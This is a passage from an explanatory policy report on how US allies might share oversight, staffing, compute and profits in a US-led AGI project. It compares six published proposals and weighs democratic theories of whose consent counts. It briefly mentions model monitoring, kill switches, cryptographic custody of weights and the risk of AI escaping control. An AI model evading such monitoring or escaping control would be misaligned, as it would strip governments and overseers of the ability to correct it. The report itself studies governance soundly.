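# Allied participation in governing a US-led AGI project

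## What allies might share in, and how things stand in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work as well as people can. American companies lead the effort to build it, and the US government is taking a growing interest in their work. If the government ends up running or closely directing that effort, should US allies have a part in it? Allies here are democratic states with a security treaty or close intelligence ties with the United States, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Australia. Many are also middle powers, meaning states with real economic or technical weight but no developer of frontier models (the most capable of their day) to match those of the US or China.

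Allies have an obvious reason to want a role. If the United States builds AGI alone, other countries would have little control over it and no assured share in the benefits, and at worst they could lose the power to run their own affairs, according to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought. The United States might gain money, engineers, and a more secure supply of chips and chipmaking machines from including them. But involving more governments would slow decisions, and adding people and buildings would give spies more opportunities. The note, which its author presents as unfinished, tentatively favours an international project led by democracies. The author's main hesitation is that well-regulated private companies might make better decisions and concentrate power less.

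### The terms

Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. Forethought's is demanding, since it requires a system to do nearly every economically useful task more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. The definition has legal consequences because Forethought's draft treaty would require members to replace the interim founding arrangement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would rule on whether AGI had arrived, and therefore on whether the five-year period had begun.

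Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The term gained a looser use on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official papers other than statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). IANS, an Indian news agency, reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to submit a legal definition. Until a definition is law, a treaty clause on "super intelligence" could be read as covering office chatbots or only systems that nobody has built yet, so negotiators would do well to define the term in the treaty itself.

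Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the training. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Forethought projects from present trends that the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

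A "US-led AGI project" is a frontier AI effort that the US government runs, contracts for or closely directs, whether or not other states belong to it.

- **A government laboratory.** The state directs the researchers and owns the weights. An ally would have one party to bargain with, and Washington could share whatever American law let it share.
- **A contract with companies.** The government pays one or more firms to do the building and writes its conditions into the deal. Forethought's design works this way, with a firm such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind doing the work and the project paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Allied rights would have to appear in the contract as well as the treaty, or the company could ignore them.
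- **Private companies under close state direction.** The firms keep their shareholders and their weights, while the state reviews their models, restricts who may use them and perhaps buys shares. Washington could hardly give an ally a vote on when to release a model if it had no such vote itself.

The United States in late 2026 is closest to the last of these, and still some way short of it.

### Four things to share, and how far to share them

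An ally might have a share in oversight, staffing, compute or profits. Oversight means seeing and influencing what the project does, including its safety tests, its decisions to release models and the rules it trains them to follow. Staffing could mean placing foreign engineers, or officials on loan from allied governments, inside the project. Sharing in compute involves deciding where the data centres are, who pays for them and who can switch them off. An ally might receive its share of the profits as equity, revenue or cheap use of the product.

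In each case the ally's role can be stronger or weaker. The table orders these degrees by how much Washington would give up, from least to most.

| Degree | What the ally has | Everyday example | In an AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to use a model, with no say over it | A library card, which the library can cancel | Allied hospitals or ministries use the model over the internet |
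| Consultation | A right to hear of a decision, and to comment, before another state takes it | A council must hear the neighbours' objections to a new building, then decides by itself | Washington briefs allied governments before a release and listens to their worries |
| Co-decision | A right to vote on a decision or to block it | Two people own a house jointly, and neither can sell it without the other's signature | A release fails unless enough allied governments vote for it |
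| Custody | Physical or cryptographic control over part of the system | A safe-deposit box opens only with the bank's key and the customer's key together | Each ally holds a piece of the key that unlocks the weights |

The difference between co-decision and custody matters when somebody breaks the agreement. If the United States overrode an ally's vote, no court could easily enforce that vote. An ally holding a second key wouldn't need a court, but it could use the key only to stop things. If it could shut down a data centre but had no vote, it could influence what went on inside only by threatening to close it.

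A state can also rank high on one scale and low on another. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" design, named after the satellite organisation, uses every degree except formal consultation. Countries that stay out but agree to stop training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access and some equity, but no vote. Member governments would vote in proportion to their equity. The founding members would also hold parts of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches, which let another party shut down a data centre or model. But the United States would have 52% of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so on everyday business an ally's vote could not change the result and would give it something closer to consultation. Its vote could affect major decisions, such as releases, which would need a two-thirds majority.

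### What Washington does now

Private companies build the leading American models, and Congress has passed no broad law regulating AI, as KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes. The executive branch has done more, mostly through voluntary arrangements with companies.

The most concrete of these is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign a similar order in late May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony after overnight lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others, according to Lennett (2026), *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under the June order, federal agencies design a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence,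 decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to pick those partners. The order expressly gives no authority for compulsory licensing. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, which also notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

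The order neither names allies nor excludes them, so an allied government or a foreign electricity company could in principle become a trusted partner if Washington and the developer both agreed. The ally would gain only early access. The test also measures only cyber skills, so a model that could do most office work but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The administration had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News did not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Curi (2026), *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, cites unnamed sources who said that reviews inside the Commerce Department have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The department's own testing centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that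 the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre's British counterpart has about eight times its budget, so Britain would bring more money to model testing than Washington does.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that faults are fixed. None of this is legally required, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord also doesn't provide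 for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could presumably choose an allied government's testing institute as its evaluator, which would let the ally examine the company's controls but give it no say over the model.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the deadline is at the start of February 2027. The outcome is hard to guess because officials in the administration disagree. Curi places Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who favour some oversight, and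 the Pentagon's Emil Michael, a member of the Force, among those who fear that new rules would slow the companies down.

The US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Trump was looking at stakes in AI companies too, and in late November he said he had thought about one in Nvidia. By 1 December he had not raised this with the company, and Bessent had argued against it, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). If the government owned shares in AI companies, it could divide the dividends with allies by treaty. Otherwise it would have to pay allies out of taxes or persuade the companies to pay them.

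### What exists for allies, and what is only proposed

Public reporting up to the start of December 2026 appears to contain no US government project to build AGI, planned or begun, and so no allied share in one. This is weak evidence, because a government might keep such a project secret. People might mistake the Super Intelligence Force or the Genesis Mission for an AGI project, but neither fits the description. The Super Intelligence Force will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in scientific research, although its founding order, quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, invokes the Manhattan Project.

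The closest thing to a formal allied role concerns supply chains. On 15 November, nine partners signed a declaration on protecting them under Pax Silica, a non-binding, US-led grouping (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea signed, but they are only four of the eight countries that Forethought would have join the United States as founding members. Two of the other signatories, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed topics for the working groups that are to follow. They include security and the adoption of AI, but none would give partners a say over how American companies train or release their models.

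Allies have commercial access to American models, but even that depends on Washington, which banned foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. American and Chinese officials have discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which VOA described as not yet operational in mid-November. Such a mechanism would fall short of consultation because neither side would hear the other's views before making a decision. Still, an ally could reasonably ask for at least as much as Beijing would get.

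Allied votes on the release of a model, allied keys to the weights and a treaty share of the profits remain proposals.

### What a designer has to settle

Anyone drafting an arrangement, or judging someone else's draft, faces a run of questions in which the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. What is the allied share for? A design meant to raise money will look different from one meant to restrain whoever controls the system, and the published proposals differ on this.
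2. Whose consent counts, given that AGI would also affect billions of people in countries with no American alliance?
3. Could foreign governments really check an abuse of power inside the United States?
4. Should allies have consultation without a vote, rights in return for what they contribute, or votes and vetoes?
5. How can foreign staff and officials work inside a secret project without making the weights easier to steal?
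6. How much can a president promise under existing American law, and what needs Congress?
7. What keeps the United States to the agreement once it has the allies' money and engineers?
8. Would American politicians accept the limits, and would allied governments accept a junior role?
9. What do allies have that Washington wants badly enough to pay for with some of its control?

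## The main proposals and what each would give allies

Six proposals published between 2023 and 2026 describe who might build AGI together, and on what terms. Some would bring in allies for their money, chips and engineers, so that democracies reach AGI well ahead of China. Others would include more governments on the grounds that no one country, including the United States, should be trusted with superintelligence. Allies who matter mainly as suppliers tend to get access and promises, while allies included to restrain other members need votes or keys.

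### Coalitions under American command

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 online essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. The big data centres would all be in the United States.

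Aschenbrenner sorts allies into two circles. The inner one would include Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their chips, and other NATO democracies for their industry. His model for it is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Taken literally, this would give allies a veto over the use of superintelligence against third countries, which is more than most of the other proposals offer. But Aschenbrenner says only that the coalition might look like the Quebec Agreement, not who would vote, whose engineers would work in the laboratory or how members would divide the money.

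The outer circle could include non-democracies. They would have no say in the project, but they would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and an American commitment not to use it offensively against them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

The political half of Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't come true so far. A blog review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that by 21 May 2026 the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so this verdict is provisional.

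Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a looser "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Its members would secure their chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported their strategy. Amodei proposed no joint laboratory and no rule for how the United States and the other members would share decisions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he still wanted the United States and its democratic allies to have strong AI for their defence, but with firm limits on using it against their own citizens. An ally could read the entente as an offer of American models and a common export policy, but not much more.

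Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a fuller plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted publicly in July 2025). He calls for a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would include countries such as Britain, some EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and Anthropic. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the US led, one American firm was the main contractor, and allies paid to join one of three tiers. The tiers reflected how much each country contributed, how much technology it received and when it got access. He adds that the programme became notorious for running late and over budget.

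Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and talent. The American government would find land, permits and power for a cluster inside the United States, and American security agencies would guard it. The partnership would start with one pilot model, trained on chips it had ordered in advance, and would then decide on each larger cluster separately, perhaps every one or two years. If these stages went well, it would absorb the remaining private and national projects, because chipmakers would sell it their best chips first or even exclusively. Each new cluster would also give allies a good opportunity to renegotiate or leave.

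Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by funding, and thinks any of them could cause gridlock or leave the US outvoted. He thinks the US would more likely notify and consult its partners, then decide itself. Partners would still have some influence, because they could refuse to join without prior agreements or withdraw later. They could use the finished model over the internet, or a licensed company or agency in each country might hold a copy of the weights and sell access locally. Local copies would give allies far more to work with, but would also create more places from which the weights could be stolen.

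### Shares for anyone, or one laboratory for the world

Two proposals don't treat allies as a special group. One of them, Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), would leave AGI development to one or more companies and invite investors worldwide, including those from rival countries, to buy shares. Bostrom describes this as close to what already exists. In his most detailed example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells shares worldwide, perhaps with a cap of around 20% for any one country. The US government regulates the company and promises not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

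A foreign government could influence such a company by voting its shares, regulating the company's products at home, lobbying the US government, or relying on whatever agreements the two governments had made. If the company were a public benefit corporation (a firm with a public mission written into its charter), the foreign government could sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission. As a last resort, the foreign government could seize data centres on its own soil.

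In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary Class A shares have one vote each, while Class C shares, perhaps for founders, have 1,000. If AGI Corp issued a billion A shares and a million C shares, all with the same dividend, the C shares would be about 0.1% of the total but carry half of the votes. A government that bought 200 million A shares would then receive about 20% of the profits but cast only 10% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but how much say allies gained would depend on how votes were divided among the share classes.

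The other extreme is a single laboratory with a legal monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one highly secure facility, under an international treaty, as the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Signatories would require cloud providers to block any other training run above a set size, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Belfield puts GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the suggested limit. MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems, such as ones for medicine, and would build more general ones only after showing that they were safe.

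MAGIC would be open to any country rather than led by the United States, although powerful states such as the United States and China might champion it. Vetted scientists from member states would work at a facility on neutral ground, perhaps in Singapore. Members would share the benefits equitably, and an ally would get what every other signatory got. According to the proposal, members could influence the direction of AI, but it gives no voting rule and explicitly sets aside whether governments would agree to any of this. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds emergency drills and a means of halting development quickly. It is dated September 2025 but refers to the 2023 British AI summit as a future event, so it is probably weak evidence of whether Miotti's views had changed.

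### Intelsat for AGI

Of the six proposals, Forethought's Intelsat for AGI is the only one with a draft treaty. Intelsat began as a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. Members held shares and voted according to their investment in the network and their use of it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar had written in 2025 about Intelsat as a model for governing AGI.

Five of the nine founding members, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, are the Five Eyes, which already share secret intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to making advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but it is left out because including it might make it harder for China to join. It could buy in later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for its chip factories. China, the EU and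 any other economy could also buy in as non-founding members. So could companies worth more than $1 trillion, but they would get no votes.

Members would contribute money, services or goods. The project would own the models its contractors built. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would share profits in proportion to their investment. The draft has no quota for allied staff, although it lists access to foreign talent among the reasons for the United States to join.

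According to Forethought's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and inspectors could check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. A Korean or Canadian firm would therefore need a licence to train above that threshold, as would any American company that hadn't won the contract. The project could move the threshold as the technology changed.

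It is unclear who would control those licences. The treaty's list of major decisions that need a two-thirds vote doesn't include approving outside training runs. It does include enforcement, which might be interpreted to cover approvals. If it isn't, approval would be an ordinary decision, and the United States could use its majority to license its own companies and refuse everyone else's. An allied negotiator should want approvals added to the list.

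Countries that stayed out of the project could still have cheap access and some equity if they were "in good standing". This means that they had verifiably not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The project would set aside a tenth of its equity for all such states. They could also trade in products made with AI, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also get a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, though the draft doesn't define the phrase.

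All other countries would lose AI-related trade entirely. Members would decide which countries were in good standing, so they could vote to withdraw an outside country's status without giving it a say. The right to buy advanced chips is listed only as a benefit for members, which suggests that even outside countries in good standing might not be able to buy them.

The author doesn't plan to continue the research behind this unfinished note, and warns that its specifics are almost certainly wrong. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having grown more hesitant since first writing the piece about having an international project at all. AI that improves its own software may speed progress up less than expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to make AI do what people intend. Both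 would weaken the case for a project meant largely to slow AI development at the dangerous moment. The author also concedes, in another footnote, that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's people.

### The six side by side

| Proposal | Who leads and builds | Who may join | Allies' say | Staff and compute | Profits and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | US government, with merged laboratories | Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO democracies | Perhaps consent before use against others | Best allied scientists; data centres in the US | Peaceful benefits, no formula |
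| Entente | Democratic governments and private laboratories | Democracies, with benefits for their supporters | No rule | Joint control of chip supply | Benefits for supporters, no formula |
| MAGIC | Treaty organisation with one facility | Any country | Collective, no voting rule | Vetted scientists from members; neutral site | Equitable sharing among members |
| Allied partnership | US government and companies | Liberal democracies allied to the US | Notice, consultation, exit | Allied talent, chips and energy; cluster in the US | Use of the model, perhaps a licensed copy |
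| Open Global Investment | One or more companies under the host's laws | Any investor, including governments | Shareholder votes and home regulation | Company's own staff, perhaps with US vetting; some data centres abroad | Dividends and gains on shares |
| Intelsat for AGI | Intergovernmental body with hired companies | Nine founders, then others | Weighted votes, with force on major decisions | No staff quota; half of compute outside the US | Profit by investment, plus a tenth of equity for states in good standing |

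Belfield's partnership would give allies benefits but no part in decisions, as he openly acknowledges. Amodei's entente is similar, as far as he has described it. Aschenbrenner's and Forethought's designs each have an outer circle whose members would receive benefits but no vote. In Forethought's design, that circle could include NATO allies such as Italy, France and Poland, which are not founders of the project and would have to buy in or settle for good standing. MAGIC and The Project promise allies more, but neither text includes the clauses needed to guarantee it.

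### One project or several

Forethought thinks most of the gains come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. With no competitor close behind, the developer could pause for a few months while AI was improving fast, could hold back military uses and would have fewer copies of the weights to guard. This view draws on the argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI may determine what happens next for everyone. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other states without bloodshed or prevent anyone else from catching up. Forethought calls this scenario speculative, but if one project is going to have that power anyway, it would be better for it to answer to several governments.

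Hausenloy and colleagues support a monopoly for a related reason. They argue that safer designs will probably be slower and less capable, so unsafe ones would win in a competitive market. They admit that a variety of research groups would likely make faster progress on safety. Belfield estimates that his proposed partnership would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. He accepts that this concentrates power, but points out that rising costs were already concentrating it. Bostrom takes no side. He argues that competition should bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is basically another general-purpose technology, but that if it carries a serious risk of escaping control, the leader needs to be able to stop, which competition prevents.

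The case for a monopoly depends on how quickly capabilities would jump once AI was doing much of the research. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, a monopoly would add a great deal of safety. If progress stayed fairly steady, it would mostly lead to higher prices and worse models. A monopoly would also leave allies more dependent on their say in governing the project, because a country that fell out with the supplier could not go to another. Belfield's design combines a near-monopoly with mere consultation, which looks like the worst combination for an ally. Intelsat for AGI also proposes a monopoly but gives allies votes.

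Creating one of these bodies would not by itself give it a monopoly on AGI. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and its partners ran their own satellite system, Intersputnik, alongside Intelsat. A monopoly would need an enforceable agreement among all the capable states, and he doubts that they would currently sign one. Forethought's answer is to threaten exclusion from AI trade, but that threat would be much weaker against a country that could make its own chips.

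### State or company

Aschenbrenner wants government command because he sees superintelligence as the most powerful weapon, and he thinks a chief executive should not control it any more than a nuclear arsenal. He trusts the old system of constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than the laboratories' new governance structures, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". The old system would reassure an ally only as far as the ally trusts American institutions.

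Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, because the government would have to either pay market price, which would run into trillions of dollars, or seize the companies and fight them in court. Technology firms also make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, so a plan that took away their AI profits could hurt the whole stock market. He prefers a partnership in which the firms can still make money. Forethought's proposal is closer to public ownership, as the companies would be contractors and could hold only non-voting shares in the project.

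Bostrom favours private ownership partly because rich and influential owners in many countries would have a reason to resist the company's seizure by the US government or anyone else. Company law also already exists, whereas governments would need years to negotiate a treaty organisation. Under his model, a company and a government would each hold some power over the project, so neither could do entirely as it liked. He sees two drawbacks for other countries. Most of the tax on the company's profits would go to the state where it is incorporated, and people may feel that an ordinary American corporation should not usher in a new era.

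Bostrom raises a third drawback when he discusses defence contractors. An American committee that reviews foreign investment can block a foreign purchase, or approve it only with limits on the investor's votes and access to information. Open Global Investment would have Washington waive such powers just when the company has become most important to its security. The proposal's attraction is that it starts close to the present situation. Governments can already buy stock in several of the companies involved without signing anything first.

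### A closed club or an open one

The arguments for a small group are speed and secrecy. Forethought expects nine governments to agree faster than a larger number would, as Intelsat's founders did. Belfield would exclude adversaries altogether because of espionage. Bostrom doubts that an international civilian project could keep its secrets, since its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic immunity. He thinks secrecy would be daunting even for a coalition limited to allies.

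Every country left out of the project has a reason to build its own AGI or steal someone else's. Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the American company will race a little less hard, but he doesn't expect them to abandon their own programmes. MAGIC needs wide membership even more, because its moratorium would do little if some countries stayed out. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting everyone into the moratorium but only a carefully vetted few into the most advanced research. This is a sensible compromise on secrecy, but it brings back a two-tier membership in which most countries accept the moratorium without being able to see the research.

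Even the proposals for a closed club differ on whether to include Taiwan. Belfield counts it as an ally and its chipmaker TSMC as the most important link in the supply chain. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China might join, which may never happen. In effect, Forethought gives up some control over chips to lower the odds of a rival project, while Belfield accepts higher odds of a rival to keep that control. The choice also affects which other allies would be comfortable joining, since Japan might worry about anything that looked like a concession over Taiwan.

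### Against a national, private or UN project

Two of the papers compare an allied project directly with the alternatives, and Forethought's covers the drawbacks more carefully. Compared with a US-only government project, an allied one should restrain any single country, lead to a formal sharing of benefits and pool enough resources to build a bigger lead. But it would also bring more bureaucracy, which could allow a competitor to catch up or, at worst, lead to a mistake that lets AI escape control.

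Compared with regulated private companies, a single state-backed project would reduce racing and protect better against theft, but it could also abuse its power more easily and innovate less. This comparison matters most in late 2026 because Washington has announced no AGI project of its own for allies to improve on. Forethought's author is also least sure about this comparison, and the newer doubts in the footnote point towards the private route.

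A UN project would have more legitimacy than an allied one and a better chance of including China, which would help avoid a race or a conflict. Forethought still prefers an allied project because governments are more likely to agree to it. An allied project would also require fewer concessions to authoritarian states, and a deadlock in the Security Council couldn't stop it. Bostrom adds that a UN project would have to keep its work secret while employing staff from nearly 200 countries.

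Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project for security and last for feasibility, where private companies come first because they already exist. The ranks are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to the debate. Adding them up would be a mistake, since the allied project's low feasibility could outweigh all five first places. Forethought's author, who puts political feasibility first among the requirements, tentatively thinks that an allied project could meet it.

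Bostrom tries to measure fairness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so if they shared a national project equally and nobody else had any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of stocks. By this measure open shareholding is slightly fairer than nationalisation, even though the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth.

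Bostrom doesn't do the same calculation for Intelsat for AGI. A rough version, which treats each government's equity as belonging equally to its citizens and leaves out the 23% that the project would sell to later investors, gives a coefficient between 0.8 and 0.85, mainly because of the tenth set aside for countries in good standing. By this measure, the treaty design may well spread the money more evenly than open shareholding, though neither coefficient measures who makes the decisions.

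## Whose consent counts: the claims of people outside the United States

An AGI project could share its profits with the whole world and still leave every decision to one government. Its designers therefore also have to choose whom it answers to: American voters, voters in the countries that join, or everyone whose life it would change. Political philosophers have long debated who should have a say in a decision, and their two best-known answers would lead to quite different projects.

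### Who is owed a say

The all-affected principle holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Its simplicity appeals to many people, according to Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* (2024). The stricter all-subjected principle gives a say only to the people whom a law would bind. If American farm subsidies ruin a farmer in Ghana, he has a claim under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected one, because American law does not bind him.

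The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone subject to a law should have a vote on it, would give many foreigners a vote on at least some of a state's laws. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad who forge their currency or plan terrorism, so those laws apply to foreigners too. People who want to keep foreigners out of their elections sometimes fall back on the principle, but Goodin says they tend to drop it once they see this. He suspects they are protecting a privilege, much as middle-class Britons lost interest in extending the vote after winning it for themselves.

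Goodin sees one good reason for giving votes only to people who live near each other. Neighbours are almost certain to deal with each other, and they do so often, in depth and over many matters, so it makes sense for them to share a government. But nearness was only a stand-in for those four features, which dealings between people on different continents can now have too. He would add a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone whom other states affect or bind could vote. Local governments would still decide local matters, and some matters would not be open to any vote.

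Everyone would have an equal vote in this tier, provided that it dealt with a wide range of matters. Someone with little at stake in fishing rules may have a lot at stake in aviation, so people's stakes would roughly even out. Stakes wouldn't even out in a body with a single job, such as a water board. Goodin thinks people with more at stake in such a body might need more votes, although asking them how much they have at stake would invite exaggeration. An AGI project resembles a water board in that it makes one kind of product. But if that product could do nearly all cognitive work, the project's decisions would affect jobs, medicine and war, and equal votes would be easier to defend.

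*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one. It argues that on this reading the principle can no longer serve its original purpose of settling which people should make decisions together. That is a serious problem for everyday government, where almost any decision affects somebody abroad. It matters less for a few decisions about AGI, which everyone may be entitled to help make.

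### An AGI run from Washington

If the United States controlled AGI alone, nearly everyone alive would have a claim on its decisions under the all-affected principle, and often a strong one. The principle gives allies no special standing. A Nigerian office worker has a claim just as a German one does, and the Nigerian government has less money to offset the harm. An alliance matters only where it increases the effects on allied people, for example if an allied army comes to depend on American AI. The principle therefore supports an allied role only as a step towards wider participation.

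The all-subjected principle sets allies further apart from other countries, but mainly after they join. When Washington banned foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, it was instructing an American company. Foreign customers lost a service, but the ban didn't require them to do anything. If a Korean laboratory needed the project's licence to train a large model, that rule would bind it directly, and Koreans would be owed a say in the licensing rules even on this stricter principle.

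Countries that don't join are a harder case. In Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, a country that stayed out and trained a large model without permission would lose all AI-related trade. Defending this as a condition of trade that a country is free to refuse, rather than a law, is weak if AI does most of the world's work, because refusing would then mean giving up most modern commerce.

If the first AGI project could disarm other states or run the world economy, everyone would live under its rules, so both principles would give everyone a claim. But the all-subjected principle, taken literally, would give people that claim only after they had lost the power to press it.

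### What several governments add

Belfield calls a project "legitimate" if people widely accept it as fair, appropriate or right, and if it spreads the benefits broadly. He thinks AGI may change society so profoundly that the change requires democratic consent. He thinks a company has little claim to decide for humanity, and he sees a similar problem with a single country. An allied project formed by several democratically accountable governments would raise fewer concerns.

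This is partly right. If a release harmed people in Osaka, Japanese voters could at least punish a government that had a part in it. But if the United States merely consulted its partners, as Belfield expects, several governments would be held responsible for a project that only one controlled, and the Japanese prime minister could truthfully say that he had objected.

The founders of Intelsat for AGI would have real votes, and together they have about 767 million people, or 9% of a world population of roughly 8.25 billion. The United States has about 345 million of those people (45%), Japan 123 million, Germany 84 million, the United Kingdom 70 million, South Korea 52 million, Canada 42 million, Australia 28 million, the Netherlands 18 million and New Zealand 5 million.

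| Voting rule | United States | Other eight founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity in Intelsat for AGI | 52% | 15% | Up to 23% if governments buy in; another 10% carries no votes |
| One vote per founding state | 11% | 89% | None |
| One vote per person in the founding states | 45% | 55% | None |
| One vote per person worldwide | 4% | 5% | 91% |

The allies have 55% of the founding countries' population but get only 15% of the equity. The American share of 52% is much closer to proportional, at seven points above the US share of the population. Dividing each equity share by population in millions (52/345 against 15/422) gives each American a little over four times the weight of the average allied citizen.

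One vote per state would distort representation the other way. The five smallest founders, with 19% of the group's people, could outvote the other four, and each New Zealander would have more than 60 times the weight of each American. A vote weighted by population within the group is the easiest to defend on principle. Under that system, the United States would need a partner to pass anything but could block any decision requiring two-thirds of the vote.

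None of these rules helps the other 91% of the world unless their governments join. Forethought's author admits that this is unjust, but thinks such a small group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. The founders might also be slow to admit other countries. They would decide by a two-thirds vote whether to exclude a country that was ready to pay and follow the rules, and like Goodin's middle-class Britons, they would have a reason to protect their own votes.

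In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss two rules for allocating votes. Under one, a person's vote counts for more the more a decision affects her. Under the other, everyone gets the same total voting power and can spread it across decisions as they like. Neither rule gives votes for money, so investment is an odd basis for votes under either. Investors have a special claim over budgets, because they would bear the losses, but their money isn't the main thing at stake in AGI.

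### Whether people abroad trust the United States with AI

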